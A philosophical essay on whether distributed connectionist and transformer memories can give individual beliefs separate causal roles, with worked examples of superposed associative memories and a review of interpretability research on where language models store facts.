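Duplicated causes are a familiar problem for counterfactual accounts of causation, but more recent accounts can handle many of them. Christopher Hitchcock, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, among others, developed accounts on which we hold some of the actual circumstances fixed while imagining the cause absent. For example, a hospital's lights run on mains electricity, and a generator will start if the mains fails. The lights would have been on even without the mains. But if we hold the generator off,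 as it actually was, and imagine the mains failing, the lights go out. So we can say that the mains kept the lights on and the generator did not.

We can treat Clouseau's beliefs the same way, removing one while holding fixed whether he used the other. The table assumes that either belief is enough for the conclusion.

| What Clouseau reasoned from | Remove the train belief, hold use of the hotel belief fixed | Remove the hotel belief, hold use of the train belief fixed |
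|---|---|---|
| The train only | no conclusion | same conclusion |
| The hotel only | same conclusion | no conclusion |
| Both | same conclusion | same conclusion |

In the last case, the conclusion disappears only if we remove both beliefs. The revised test therefore distinguishes all three possibilities that common sense allows.

However, the revised test requires a distinction between having the hotel belief and using it. This is easy to draw in a classical model, where using a belief might consist in copying a stored sentence into working memory, because we can imagine preventing the copying while leaving the stored sentence alone. To apply the test to a distributed network, we would have to say what using the hotel belief consists in, and Clark had hoped to avoid looking for anything of that kind. With the revision, his test gives the right answer about Clouseau but loses much of what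 made it attractive.

Network A answers in a single pass, so it has nothing we could hold fixed in this way. A network that recalled facts one at a time would be more suitable. If it never recalled the fact about the hotel, we could hold that fixed, remove the fact about the train, and see what it concluded. But we would also need a way to remove one fact from weights that store both.

### Egan's argument about levels

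Egan thinks the eliminativist argument fails before these questions arise, because a distributed state can still have effects. She adds that connectionists generally treat distributed representations as having effects.

Egan then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the complex states that represent particular propositions never appear in a network's causal laws. Describing those states as representations would then only help us keep track of what the network was doing. She denies that this would make beliefs idle. She compares them to the sickle-cell gene, which is not idle even though biochemistry probably has no law about the exact structure that realises it.

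Egan makes the same point about discreteness. In molecular genetics, the gene has its own role in producing the disease, even though the chemical structures that realise it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be discrete in commonsense psychology without being discrete in a theory of networks. She also cites a simple distributed network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, that can gain or lose a single representation.

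Egan points out that nobody assumes the structures in a classical theory correspond to discrete pieces of neural hardware. If beliefs had to be discrete at every level of description, even discovering sentences in a language of thought would not be enough to save them from elimination.

An eliminativist can answer that the analogy with genes puts the network at the wrong level. Genetics and biochemistry don't compete, because biochemistry describes what realises the causes in genetics. But the argument of Ramsey and colleagues covers only network models that compete with other psychological theories. Similarly, calling caloric a discrete fluid at a higher level than molecular motion could not have saved it.

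Egan can reply that commonsense psychology is not a theory of mental processing, so a network model can compete with a semantic network without competing with common sense. Ramsey and colleagues admit that the notion of an explanatory level is "far from being a paradigm of clarity". They do not show that common sense and their networks belong to the same level, so their answer is inconclusive.

A better answer works even if the levels are different. There can be no difference in which belief was active without some difference in what realises the beliefs, just as two people whose cells are chemically identical can't differ in whether they have the sickle-cell gene. Suppose Clouseau's memory is like Network A, and that it has the same weights and receives the same input on Monday and Tuesday. It must then go through the same activations and produce the same output on both days, so it cannot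 have used the train belief on Monday and the hotel belief on Tuesday.

Egan's argument cannot get around this answer, because a higher-level description cannot supply a difference that is absent at the lower level. But the answer only shows that stored weights alone cannot determine which belief is active. Clouseau's current thoughts could also matter, because they would change the network's input. Stich's own account suggests something like this, since he supposes that one belief was more salient than the other.

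*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard 2025) makes Egan's point about levels more precise with an account of what it takes for a system to implement a computation. Causal abstraction matches the variables of a simple causal model with parts or patterns of a more detailed system. The simple model is correct if changing one of its variables has the same result as making the matching change in the detailed system.

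The simple model for Clouseau might have one variable for whether he uses the train belief, another for whether he uses the hotel belief, and a third for his conclusion. A researcher would look for network activity that matches each variable, switch that activity on or off, and check whether the conclusion changed as the model predicted. Such activity could be spread over many units, as Egan says. But the researcher must find it and limit what counts as a match, because with complicated enough matching rules almost any network would fit almost any model.

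### Causal holism

Gerard O'Brien replied to the eliminativist argument in 1991, and Stich answered him in a short paper, *Causal Holism and Commonsense Psychology*. Causal holism is the idea that everything a network has stored acts together whenever the network responds. O'Brien and Opie later proposed a view of this kind.

Someone who accepts holism can still try to defend ordinary explanations by arguing that they pick out only some of the causes. When an investigator says that a spark caused a fire, she doesn't deny that the fire also needed oxygen. Similarly, we might mention Clouseau's belief about the train because it is the most informative part of the explanation, even though everything else he believes was active too.

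But this defence does not give common sense everything it seems to require. According to the principle of individual efficacy, on which Stich's argument relies, the belief about the hotel might have played no part at all, rather than a part that nobody mentions. Similarly, if another spark, in a different room, went out before anything caught fire, the investigator can say that it did not contribute to the fire. A holist about Clouseau's memory cannot say the same of his belief about the hotel.

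Whether a network is holistic depends on how it stores information. The networks of Ramsey and colleagues combine distribution with superposition, but distribution alone makes it little harder to tell which stored fact was used. If one fact is spread over fifty weights and another over fifty different weights, a researcher can ask which fifty were in use. This is harder when both facts are stored in the same fifty weights, because any process that uses the weights for one fact also uses the weights for the other. The eliminativist argument should therefore be about superposition, and Egan's observation that spread-out states can have effects does not answer it. But it remains open whether even superposition makes it impossible to separate the effects of two facts.

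### Two facts in the same four weights

A very small memory shows that it does not always do so. It has two input units, two output units, and no hidden units, biases or squashing function, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each fact links a key, a pattern for the fact's subject, to a value, a pattern for what the memory should recall about that subject.

| Fact | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
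| The morning train is out of service | (0.6, 0.8) | (5, 10) |
| The village hotel is closed | (0.8, −0.6) | (10, 5) |

To store a fact, we multiply each number in its value by each number in its key, just as we did to bind a filler to a role. The result, called an outer product, has one number for each of the four weights. To store both facts, we add their outer products.

| Weight | Share from the train fact | Share from the hotel fact | Stored weight |
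|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 8 | −3 | 5 |

Each weight helps to encode both facts, so the storage is superpositional. To recall something, we give the memory an input, or probe, which we can think of as what Clouseau is currently considering. For any probe q, the output is

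output = (q · train key) × train value + (q · hotel key) × hotel value

The dot stands for the dot product, which we calculate by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results.

If Clouseau is considering how the butler travelled, the probe might be the train key, (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with itself is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its dot product with the hotel key is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the two keys are orthogonal, or at right angles. The outputs are 11 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 5 and 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10, which together are the value for the train. The fact about the hotel contributes nothing to this output, which would still be (5, 10) if we subtracted that fact's shares from all four weights.

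A holist might object that the hotel fact does have effects here, but that they cancel out. Its shares do add 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 to the first output through one connection and subtract 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 through the other. But because these contributions add up to zero, they can't affect anything after the output units, including Clouseau's conclusion. So it seems right to say that the hotel fact was idle in explaining his conclusion.

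Now suppose the probe is (0.96, 0.28), perhaps because Clouseau is considering the butler's whole story. Its dot product is 0.8 with the train key and 0.6 with the hotel key. The train fact contributes 0.8 × (5, 10) = (4, 8), and the hotel fact contributes 0.6 × (10, 5) = (6, 3). The output is the sum, (10, 11). Both facts are active, and we can calculate how much each contributes.

### Testing the memory for a backup

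We can also apply both versions of Clark's test to this memory. Suppose that a further unit adds the two outputs and that, if the total is more than 10, Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying. If one probe does not lead to this conclusion, another follows. Clouseau begins with the train key, which gives a total of 15, so he reaches his conclusion without using the hotel key.

If we subtract the train fact's shares from the weights, the train key gives a total of 0. The memory then tries the hotel key, which gives 15, and Clouseau reaches the same conclusion. Clark's original test therefore fails to count the train fact as a cause, as Stich said it would. The revised test also keeps the memory from trying the hotel key, since it did not actually try it. Clouseau then does not reach the conclusion, so the revised test correctly identifies the train fact as the cause of his conclusion,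 even though neither fact has a weight of its own.

In the mixed probe, the train fact contributes 12 to the total and the hotel fact contributes 9, making 21. If no further probe follows, removing the train fact prevents the conclusion, but removing the hotel fact does not. The hotel fact therefore counts as idle if the only test is whether the conclusion would still follow without it, even though it supplied three-sevenths of the total. Both facts would be necessary if the conclusion required a total of more than 15, and either would be enough if it required more than 8.

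In this memory, then, whether a fact was active is often a matter of degree. This is probably compatible with common sense. Alice might say, without sounding strange, that she went to the office mainly to see her assistant and partly to send e-mails. The principle of individual efficacy requires only that a question about a belief's role typically has a definite answer, and "a small role" may be definite enough.

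Complete idleness, though, would be rare in a large memory of this kind. With two input units, at most two keys can be orthogonal, so a third fact's key must overlap with at least one of the first two. More input units allow more orthogonal keys, but even with 10,000, two randomly chosen keys of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.01 or −0.01. An unrelated fact would then contribute about a hundredth of what it contributes when it is itself recalled. A hundred unrelated facts, if their values also point in random directions, would together contribute about a tenth. We could reasonably call any one of them idle, but we could not ignore the combined effect of a million.

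The example shows that superposition does not always make it senseless to ask which stored fact was active, but it does not refute the argument of Ramsey and colleagues, because this memory has no hidden units and we chose its two keys ourselves. In a network that has learned its weights, we would have to find the corresponding division.

### Why a trained network may have no unique traces

We cannot tell from the four weights that we built them from the facts about the train and the hotel. The weights are also the sum of two other outer products, one linking the key (1, 0) to the value (11, 10) and one linking the key (0, 1) to the value (−2, 5). How we divide the weights does not change the memory's response to any probe. But under the new division, neither part is idle when the probe is (0.6, 0.8). The first contributes (6.6, 6) and the second contributes (−1.6, 4).

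We have good reason to prefer the original division here, because we know how we constructed the weights and are assuming that the original keys are the patterns Clouseau's mind uses when he thinks about the train and the hotel. We will call each fact's share of the weights its trace. To identify traces in a network trained by backpropagation, one might similarly look at how training produced its weights.

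An initially promising approach is to define the trace of "Dogs have fur" as the sum of all the weight changes made while the network trained on that proposition. Each training step adds to each layer's weights the outer product of the error signals at the receiving units and the activations of the sending units, scaled by the step size. Because these changes are additive, Network A's weights would be the sum of its random starting weights and 16 such traces.

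But traces defined this way are a poor match for beliefs. Network A accepts "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set, so this belief would have no trace. The error signals also depend on what the network has already learned, so each trace partly reflects the other propositions.

Suppose a single output unit has no squeezing function and its weights start at zero. It should output 1 for each of two keys, which have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. If we train it on both until the error disappears, its weights will be 0.625 times the first key plus 0.625 times the second. Its output for each key is then 0.625 × (1 + 0.6) = 1, so each fact's trace supplies part of the output for the other fact.

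Clark's test depends on what would happen without the second belief, which can now mean two things. If we subtract the second trace, the answer to the first key falls to 0.625 and the answer to the second falls to 0.375. If we instead train a new unit on the first fact alone, its answers are 1 and 0.6. By the standard used for Network A, which required an output above 0.9, subtraction removes both beliefs, while training a new unit removes only the second. So if an action depended on the first belief alone, subtraction would make it wrongly appear that the second had helped to cause it.

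Hidden units add another complication because they squeeze their total input into a limited range. Suppose that two traces each add 2 to the total of a hidden unit that would otherwise have a total of 0. The unit's activation is 0.5 with neither trace, 0.88 with one, and 0.98 with both. Whichever trace we add first seems to contribute 0.38 and the other only 0.10, although the two are alike. We could credit each with the average, 0.24, but this convention would not show that the network had used the traces equally.

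A similar problem arises in the philosophy of memory. On the causal theory of memory, people remember an event only if their earlier experience of it left a trace that helps to cause their present recollection. Some recent defenders of the theory think of these traces as distributed in a network. Robins objects that we cannot track the causal history of individual memories on such an account, because we cannot distinguish one trace from another. Her objection does not depend on any view about eliminativism. A causal theorist has to connect one recollection with one past experience, just as a common-sense explanation of Clouseau's conclusion has to connect it with one of his beliefs.

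Neuroscientists also have trouble deciding where a memory trace in a real brain begins and ends. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace points out that the precision of researchers' instruments typically determines where they draw the boundaries of whatever carries a memory. If they add a few neurons to a group thought to carry a memory, the larger group could be a better approximation of the same carrier, or it could be a different carrier.

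Blurred boundaries alone do not seriously threaten the principle of individual efficacy. An avalanche can start on one mountain and not the next, even though nobody can say exactly where one ends and the other begins. The threat is more serious if a network can be divided into traces in several ways, and which traces were active depends on the division. A researcher could look for a division that correctly predicted the effects of many different changes to the network, including changes not used to choose it. But if two divisions did equally well, Clouseau's belief about the hotel could be idle on one and active on the other, and nothing in the network would settle which was right.

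## Networks built to give each belief its own causal role

In a very small network, one can work out what every weight does, even though it may be impossible to say where one belief's encoding ends in a large trained network. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, used a small network to attack the eliminativist argument. They took the argument to assume that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, all the other representations they encode are active too. On this assumption, if the same weights stored Clouseau's beliefs about the train and the hotel, he could never use the belief about the train without activating the one about the hotel.

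Forster and Saidel offered a counterexample: a very simple network, cited by Egan, that can gain or lose a single distributed representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups their reply with the view that a sophisticated enough analysis can identify which pieces of stored information had an effect.

Forster and Saidel concluded that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories, each with its own limitations, and expected the two to develop together where their subject matter overlaps. Saidel's dissertation, *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism*, takes a similar position. It argues that connectionist models are the right models of the mind because they best explain learning, but that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are also appropriate.

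### Deleting one of three facts

The following example shows how a network with hidden units can lose one distributed representation and keep the rest. The network, which is not Forster and Saidel's, has three input units, three hidden units and one output unit, and it stores three propositions with the input codes (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The hidden units have no bias, and each has the weights 0.69, 0.69 and −1.10 in a different order. Every proposition therefore gives one hidden unit an activation of 0.8 and the other two 0.4.

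The three weights to the output unit are all 5, and its bias is −5. For each proposition, the unit's total input is 5 × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) − 5 = 3, so its output is 0.95, which counts as "true".

Suppose that we want the network to reject "Dogs have fur" without changing its other answers. The total for that proposition has to fall from 3 to −3, while the totals for the others stay at 3. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the changes to the output weights, then

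0.8d₁ + 0.4d₂ + 0.4d₃ = −6

0.4d₁ + 0.8d₂ + 0.4d₃ = 0

0.4d₁ + 0.4d₂ + 0.8d₃ = 0

The solution is −11.25, 3.75 and 3.75, which makes the new weights −6.25, 8.75 and 8.75. The last column of the table gives the result of changing only the first weight, from 5 to −2.5.

| Proposition | Hidden pattern | Original output | All three weights changed | First weight changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
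| Fish have gills | (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Cats have paws | (0.4, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Someone who assumed that the first hidden unit stored "Dogs have fur", and changed only that unit to remove it, would damage the other two facts. But a change spread over all three weights removes only that fact, just as Henry can forget where the keys are without losing his other beliefs.

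If we deleted "Fish have gills" in the same way, the output for "Dogs have fur" would still be 0.95. So all the output weights that help store the fact about fish are active when the network classifies "Dogs have fur", but storing that fact makes no difference to the network's answer. This contradicts the assumption that Forster and Saidel attacked.

The method needs enough adjustable numbers. Three output weights and a bias allow at most four answers to vary independently, so a network with many more propositions would also need changes to its hidden units. Network A has only five adjustable numbers in its output layer for 16 propositions, so deleting one answer would probably also shift the hidden patterns for other propositions. New output weights might compensate, but one would have to check this with the trained weights, since some answers might depend on the weights in ways too similar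 to separate.

### Ramsey's rejoinder

William Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel in the same year, 1994. He mainly objected that no feature of their model is both causally discrete and truly distributed.

Pentti Kanerva's 1988 design, Sparse Distributed Memory, illustrates the first half of this criticism. It typically has a million memory locations and writes each new item into about a thousand of them, so two unrelated items share only about one location on average. Erasing one item hardly affects the others, but only because they are stored almost separately. A filing system that kept copies of each letter in a thousand different drawers would have much the same property.

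Whether Ramsey's criticism succeeds depends on what "distributed" means. Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 standard rules out any counterexample, because isolating the representation of one proposition would show that the network was not widely distributed. The rejoinder is only interesting if the definition leaves open whether such a representation can be isolated.

In 1991, Tim van Gelder proposed a definition of distributed representation with superposition at its core. He distinguished superposition from extendedness, in which many units or weights represent one item. By this standard, Sparse Distributed Memory is highly extended but only slightly superposed. The output layer of the three-fact network is completely superposed, because every proposition uses all three weights, and deleting a fact changes all three. Ramsey's criticism therefore does not apply to every possible counterexample.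 It applies to Forster and Saidel's own network only to the extent that its separable representations use different units or weights.

Ramsey could still object that the example has a discrete change but no discrete state. No separate part of the original weights, 5, 5 and 5, stores the fact about dogs. If the network had more output weights than propositions, there would also be many ways to delete the fact cleanly, and no reason to call one of them the removal of the belief itself. The objection is reasonable if common sense requires each belief to be a separate thing inside us. But Henry's case requires only that a person can lose one belief and keep the rest, and the three-fact network meets that requirement.

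Forster and Saidel had also challenged the argument from projectability. Ramsey was more inclined to agree with them on this point, and he offered a revised account of what he and his co-authors should have said. He continued to defend the causal argument without such a concession.

### Which beliefs have to be able to stay idle

Subotić's (2021) Serbian article on folk psychology and modern connectionism, *Zdravorazumska psihologija, eliminativizam i sadašnjost konekcionizma*, discusses a related defence of belief by Terence Horgan and John Tienson. Besides occurrent and dispositional beliefs, Horgan and Tienson recognise information that a system has morphologically. A system has information in this way when its structure makes it behave in accordance with the information without ever producing a state that represents it. In a network, that structure is the weights.

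Horgan and Tienson then list five combinations of an active state and an idle one. They argue that common sense is committed to only one of them, in which an occurrent belief is active while a merely dispositional belief is idle. A network can satisfy this by producing the pattern for one belief but not for another. In their view, common sense leaves open whether individual pieces of morphological information can also be active or idle, and this is an empirical question.

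Horgan and Tienson's account fits Clouseau if he brought the fact about the train to mind. But the woman who reaches for her light switch without thinking may be relying on morphological information, and we would still explain her movement by what she believes. So Horgan and Tienson may slightly understate what common sense commits us to.

Subotić rejects their defence for a different reason. She relies on Ramsey's 1992 argument that, in an inactive network, the smallest structure that represents anything is the whole network, with the traces of all its contents superimposed. In her view, a network's answer follows from everything it has stored, and it is up to Horgan and Tienson to show that one piece of information takes part in the processing while another does not.

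The three-fact network meets part of this burden. Its answer about dogs does not depend on whether it has stored the fact about fish, even though the same weights store both. It does not meet the rest because it only classifies propositions and never reasons from one to another.

### The objection that these networks are toys

Critics of the 1990 paper objected that Networks A and B were toy models. Such networks might never scale up to hold as much as a person knows, and they draw no conclusions from stored premises. They also do not learn one fact at a time, whereas Henry can learn where his keys are from a single remark without forgetting anything else he knew about keys.

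Good evidence supports the complaint about learning. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes an experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add one to other numbers, and then trained it on a new set of sums. Within about ten trials of the new training, it got only 1 per cent of the old problems right, and by 15 trials it got none right. They found the same sudden forgetting when they simulated an experiment on human memory in which people forget an earlier list gradually as they learn a later one. Roger Ratcliff also found it in networks of various types.

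The three-fact network shows why this happens. Suppose we train it to reject "Dogs have fur", using only that example and adjusting only the output weights. Backpropagation lowers each weight in proportion to the activation of its hidden unit, and stops with the weights at 0, 2.5 and 2.5. The output for "Dogs have fur" is then 0.05, but the output for each of the other propositions has fallen to 0.12. It was possible to remove one fact without affecting the other two, but ordinary training did not do so because it did not use their patterns.

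Modellers have reduced such forgetting by making the representations of different items overlap less, or by continuing to train on old items alongside new ones. Reducing the overlap makes a network less able to apply what it has learned about dogs to cats, and less like the networks in the eliminativist argument. If people's memories avoid catastrophic forgetting mainly by keeping items apart, the antecedent of the 1990 conditional is probably false of us.

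In that case, Ramsey and colleagues' reply that their conditional would still be true does not show that people have no beliefs. To reach that conclusion, an eliminativist has to show that some network of the right kind could do what human memory does, including learning a fact from a single remark.

Defenders of belief face a similar complaint, because Forster and Saidel's network is also very simple. Its size does not matter if the claim is that shared storage always makes separate causal roles impossible, since a single counterexample refutes that claim. But such a small network cannot show that separate roles are common in large networks, that training tends to produce them, or that human memory has them. An eliminativist could accept the counterexample and argue instead that brains are unlike it, which would require evidence about brains.

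The same limit applies to Network A, which at most shows that a system can sort propositions into true and false without a separate state for each. Hugh Clapin emphasised this in "Connectionism isn't magic". He took the eliminativist argument to be that folk psychology is in trouble if a system can behave in a cognitively interesting way that we cannot explain by internal symbols. He replied that we can accept that Network A is such a system and still keep folk psychology. A pocket calculator also does something cognitively interesting without having beliefs, but nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs.

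This is a good reply to anyone who draws conclusions about people directly from Network A. It is less effective against the conditional claim about what would follow if human memory stored information in the same way. To answer that claim, Clapin needs the further claim that such networks could supplement a psychology of beliefs. For example, a network might explain how a person recognises a dog, while beliefs explain why she crosses the road to avoid it. But if the network also correctly explained how she remembers that dogs bite, it would describe the same state that the psychology of beliefs calls a belief, and the question of whether that state is discrete would return.

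### Larger networks and Subotić's limited eliminativism

Subotić also regards Network A as a toy and asks whether more powerful networks support the eliminativist. She considers long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM processes a sequence one item at a time. Gates control what enters its memory cells, what the cells keep and what they pass on, so the network can use information from much earlier in the sequence.

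One of Subotić's two examples is a model by Tsung-Hsien Wen and Steve Young that produces sentences for dialogue systems. They tested it on conversations about finding a restaurant or hotel and buying a laptop or television, and people rated its sentences more informative and natural than those of rival models. The other model classifies people's mental states from recordings of their brain waves, with 97.5 per cent accuracy. Subotić observes that describing these models and the LSTM design never required mentioning beliefs or desires.

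She calls her conclusion eliminativism of limited influence. Connectionist cognitive science does not need folk psychology as a theory, but historians and other scholars can keep using it as a helpful way of talking. A historian should still write that Cato wanted Rome to destroy Carthage, and nobody should expect the historian to describe the networks in Cato's brain instead.

The two models give this conclusion little support. A complete description of a computer's circuits need not mention chess, even when the computer is playing it, so the absence of a word from an engineering description does not show that nothing in the system corresponds to it. Neither model was meant to explain how people store what they believe. The brain-wave model sorted recordings of people's mental states, and the dialogue model put into words what the system had to convey. To learn whether a large network can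 store beliefs separately, one would want to know which propositions it stores and be able to remove one.

Subotić's conclusion is also weaker than the one in the 1990 conditional because, like Stich's in 1983, it allows that people have beliefs even if science has no use for them. She seems content with this, since she describes everyday talk of beliefs as neutral about whether beliefs exist.

### Memories that hold thousands of facts

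Mathematicians can now analyse networks that store far more facts than the examples from the 1990s. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in a text. The paper treats the transformer's layers as associative memories, which return a value when given a key, as Clouseau's four-weight memory did. In the paper's artificial task, each fact links a subject and a relation to an answer.

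They prove that the number of facts such a memory can hold grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. A transformer with a single layer of attention can store the facts in its attention weights or in the feed-forward network that follows, and can trade one off against the other. The task therefore does not determine where a given fact is stored, so anyone who wanted to find and remove it would have to examine the particular transformer.

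A rough calculation shows how so many facts can fit. Suppose a memory has 1,000 input units and 1,000 output units, and therefore a million weights. Each of 10,000 facts has a random key and a random value, both vectors of length 1, and the memory stores the sum of their outer products. With only 1,000 input units, the keys can't all be orthogonal, so the facts must interfere.

To recall a fact, we present its key and compare the output with each of the 10,000 values, using the dot product as a score. The correct value scores about 1. Every other fact also adds a little to the score, typically about

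(1/√1000) × (1/√1000) = 0.001

with a random sign. Because the signs are random, 10,000 such contributions add up to only about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. Even the best of the wrong values will usually score only about 0.4, so the memory gives the right answer. With a million facts, the interference would be as large as the correct score, and recall would fail. Doubling the number of input and output units would allow roughly four times as many facts, in line with the fourfold increase in weights.

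We can delete a fact from this memory by subtracting its outer product, which changes nearly all of the million weights by about 0.001 each, roughly 1 per cent of a typical weight. The score for the deleted fact's value falls from about 1 to about 0, while the scores for the other facts change by only about 0.001. By van Gelder's standard this memory is fully superposed, since every weight helps to store every fact, yet we can delete any of its 10,000 facts with almost no effect on the others.

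This result relies on random keys, whereas a network that had learned about animals would probably give similar keys to dogs and cats. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) is about recall in transformers when the vectors for different items are not at right angles. With such overlap, deleting a fact can leave the memory's answer unchanged. Suppose the keys for dogs and cats have a dot product of 0.8, and the memory links both to the value for fur. When we present the key for dogs, fur scores 1 from the fact about dogs and 0.8 from the fact about cats. If we subtract the outer product for dogs, fur still scores 0.8, and the memory still returns fur for dogs.

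One could instead choose a change that deletes the answer about dogs but leaves the answer about cats alone, as in the three-fact network. But this is not obviously a better model of forgetting. A person who forgot ever having learned that dogs have fur might still say that they do, because dogs resemble cats. By contrast, hardly anything else Henry knows would lead him to look for the car keys in the refrigerator, so a memory of this kind could lose his belief that they are there without disturbing his other beliefs.

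## Whether transformers meet the argument's conditions

Training on a vast amount of text determines how a language model stores facts, so researchers have to examine the trained model to find out how it stores, for example, the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument has three conditions: the network's storage is widely distributed, its hidden units have no comfortable interpretation, and someone offers it as a model of cognition. A transformer could meet the first two and still have no bearing on whether people have beliefs, because the 1990 argument is about human memory.

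### How a transformer predicts the next word

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that its input is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It starts by replacing each token with a vector that is the same wherever that token appears. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that at this stage the vector for a word carries no information about the words around it. The model then passes the vectors through many layers, each of which updates the vector at every position:

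new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and all the earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and combines information from the positions in those proportions. Suppose that at the word "is" one head gives "Dallas" a score of 2 and "capital" a score of 1. If we ignore the other words, "Dallas" gets a share of e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and "capital" gets 0.27. The scores depend on the current vectors, so the same head can combine information differently in another sentence.

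The feed-forward part works on each position separately, with the same weights for all of them. Like Network A, it has one layer of hidden units, which researchers usually call neurons, between its input and its output. Mor Geva and colleagues suggested in 2021 that it works as an associative memory, much like the one that stored Clouseau's two facts. On this reading, every neuron has a key k, which determines what it responds to, and a value v, which it adds to the vector when it responds:

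feed-forward output = g(k₁ · x)v₁ + g(k₂ · x)v₂ + …

Here x is the current vector, and g is a function that turns a neuron's total input into its activation, as the squeezing function does in Network A.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to assign a probability to every possible next token. In training, backpropagation adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring from this training that a model only predicts tokens. The training task also does not determine how the model stores facts, just as the task of outputting "true" or "false" did not determine how Network A stored them.

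### Where a transformer stores a fact

The first searches seemed to find facts in specific places. In 2021 Damai Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons", single neurons whose activity appeared to control a model's answer about a particular fact. A year later Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, the researcher corrupts the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", and the model no longer answers correctly. In the third, the researcher corrupts them again but restores the original activations in one part of the model. The more likely this makes the answer "Paris", the more important that part seems to be.

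Meng and colleagues got the largest effects by restoring feed-forward layers around the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar site in four newer models, and a later site, mostly involving attention, at the position of the answer. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together because restoring a single layer has little effect, which suggests that no one layer holds the whole fact.

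Causal tracing now looks like a poor guide to where a model stores facts, partly because of Hase and colleagues' 2023 results on editing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing results also depend on wording. Tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third phrasing. A model presumably doesn't store the tower's location separately for each phrasing, so tracing seems to measure where the model does important processing for a particular sentence, which may not be where it stores the fact.

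In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process a name before a model can answer a question about it. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At the position of the name, they passed the vector only through the layers they were testing, and for the layers in between they used activations from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the layers in between. They tested 2,000 prompts on each of two 8-billion-parameter models. After finding the layers the model normally needs, they looked for a different set, often deeper in the model, that would also produce the answer.

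| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average number of layers needed | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Prompts where the needed layers were not all adjacent | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different set that also worked | 80% | 83% |
| Average number of layers in the different set | 8.5 | 9.5 |

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store a fact across several layers, which have to work together to recall it, and that the usual picture of facts sitting in particular feed-forward layers is misleading. Their evidence is indirect. As they acknowledge, a layer may be necessary for recall because it supplies part of the answer, or because it puts the name into a form that a later layer can use. A layer that only converts the name would store none of the fact. The feed-forward layers may also not hold all the facts, since *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites evidence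 that attention holds a substantial share.

Other research has found something much more localised. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or organisation, whatever the question about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidates for 198 of 200 well-known names were in the first six of 28 layers. When they multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at almost 1. They found similarly selective effects for 131 of the 200 neurons. When they replaced a name with "X" and activated the right neuron at that position, the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63 per cent of questions, compared with 2 per cent when they activated the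 wrong neuron.

These neurons are not stored beliefs. Suppressing the Obama neuron damages the model's recall of many facts at once, whereas Henry forgets only where the keys are. The neuron is more like the weights that "dogs" used in Network A, or the state that Gareth Evans expected to underlie a speaker's understanding of a name. Reversing an activation is also a larger change than removing it. If a neuron normally adds a times its value to the vector, setting its activation to zero subtracts a times the value, but setting it to −3a subtracts 4a times the value. The model may fail partly because the intervention pushes the vector away from Obama, and not only because the model has lost something it needed. The effects were weaker in six other models.

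On balance, the evidence suggests that transformers store individual facts in a distributed way. The 1990 condition is stricter, since it requires that nobody could isolate the representation of a single proposition. Researchers have not yet done so reliably, but that is only weak evidence that it is impossible. A transformer might store facts so that each could be removed cleanly, as in the million-weight memory, but spread them over several layers and under keys that nobody has identified.

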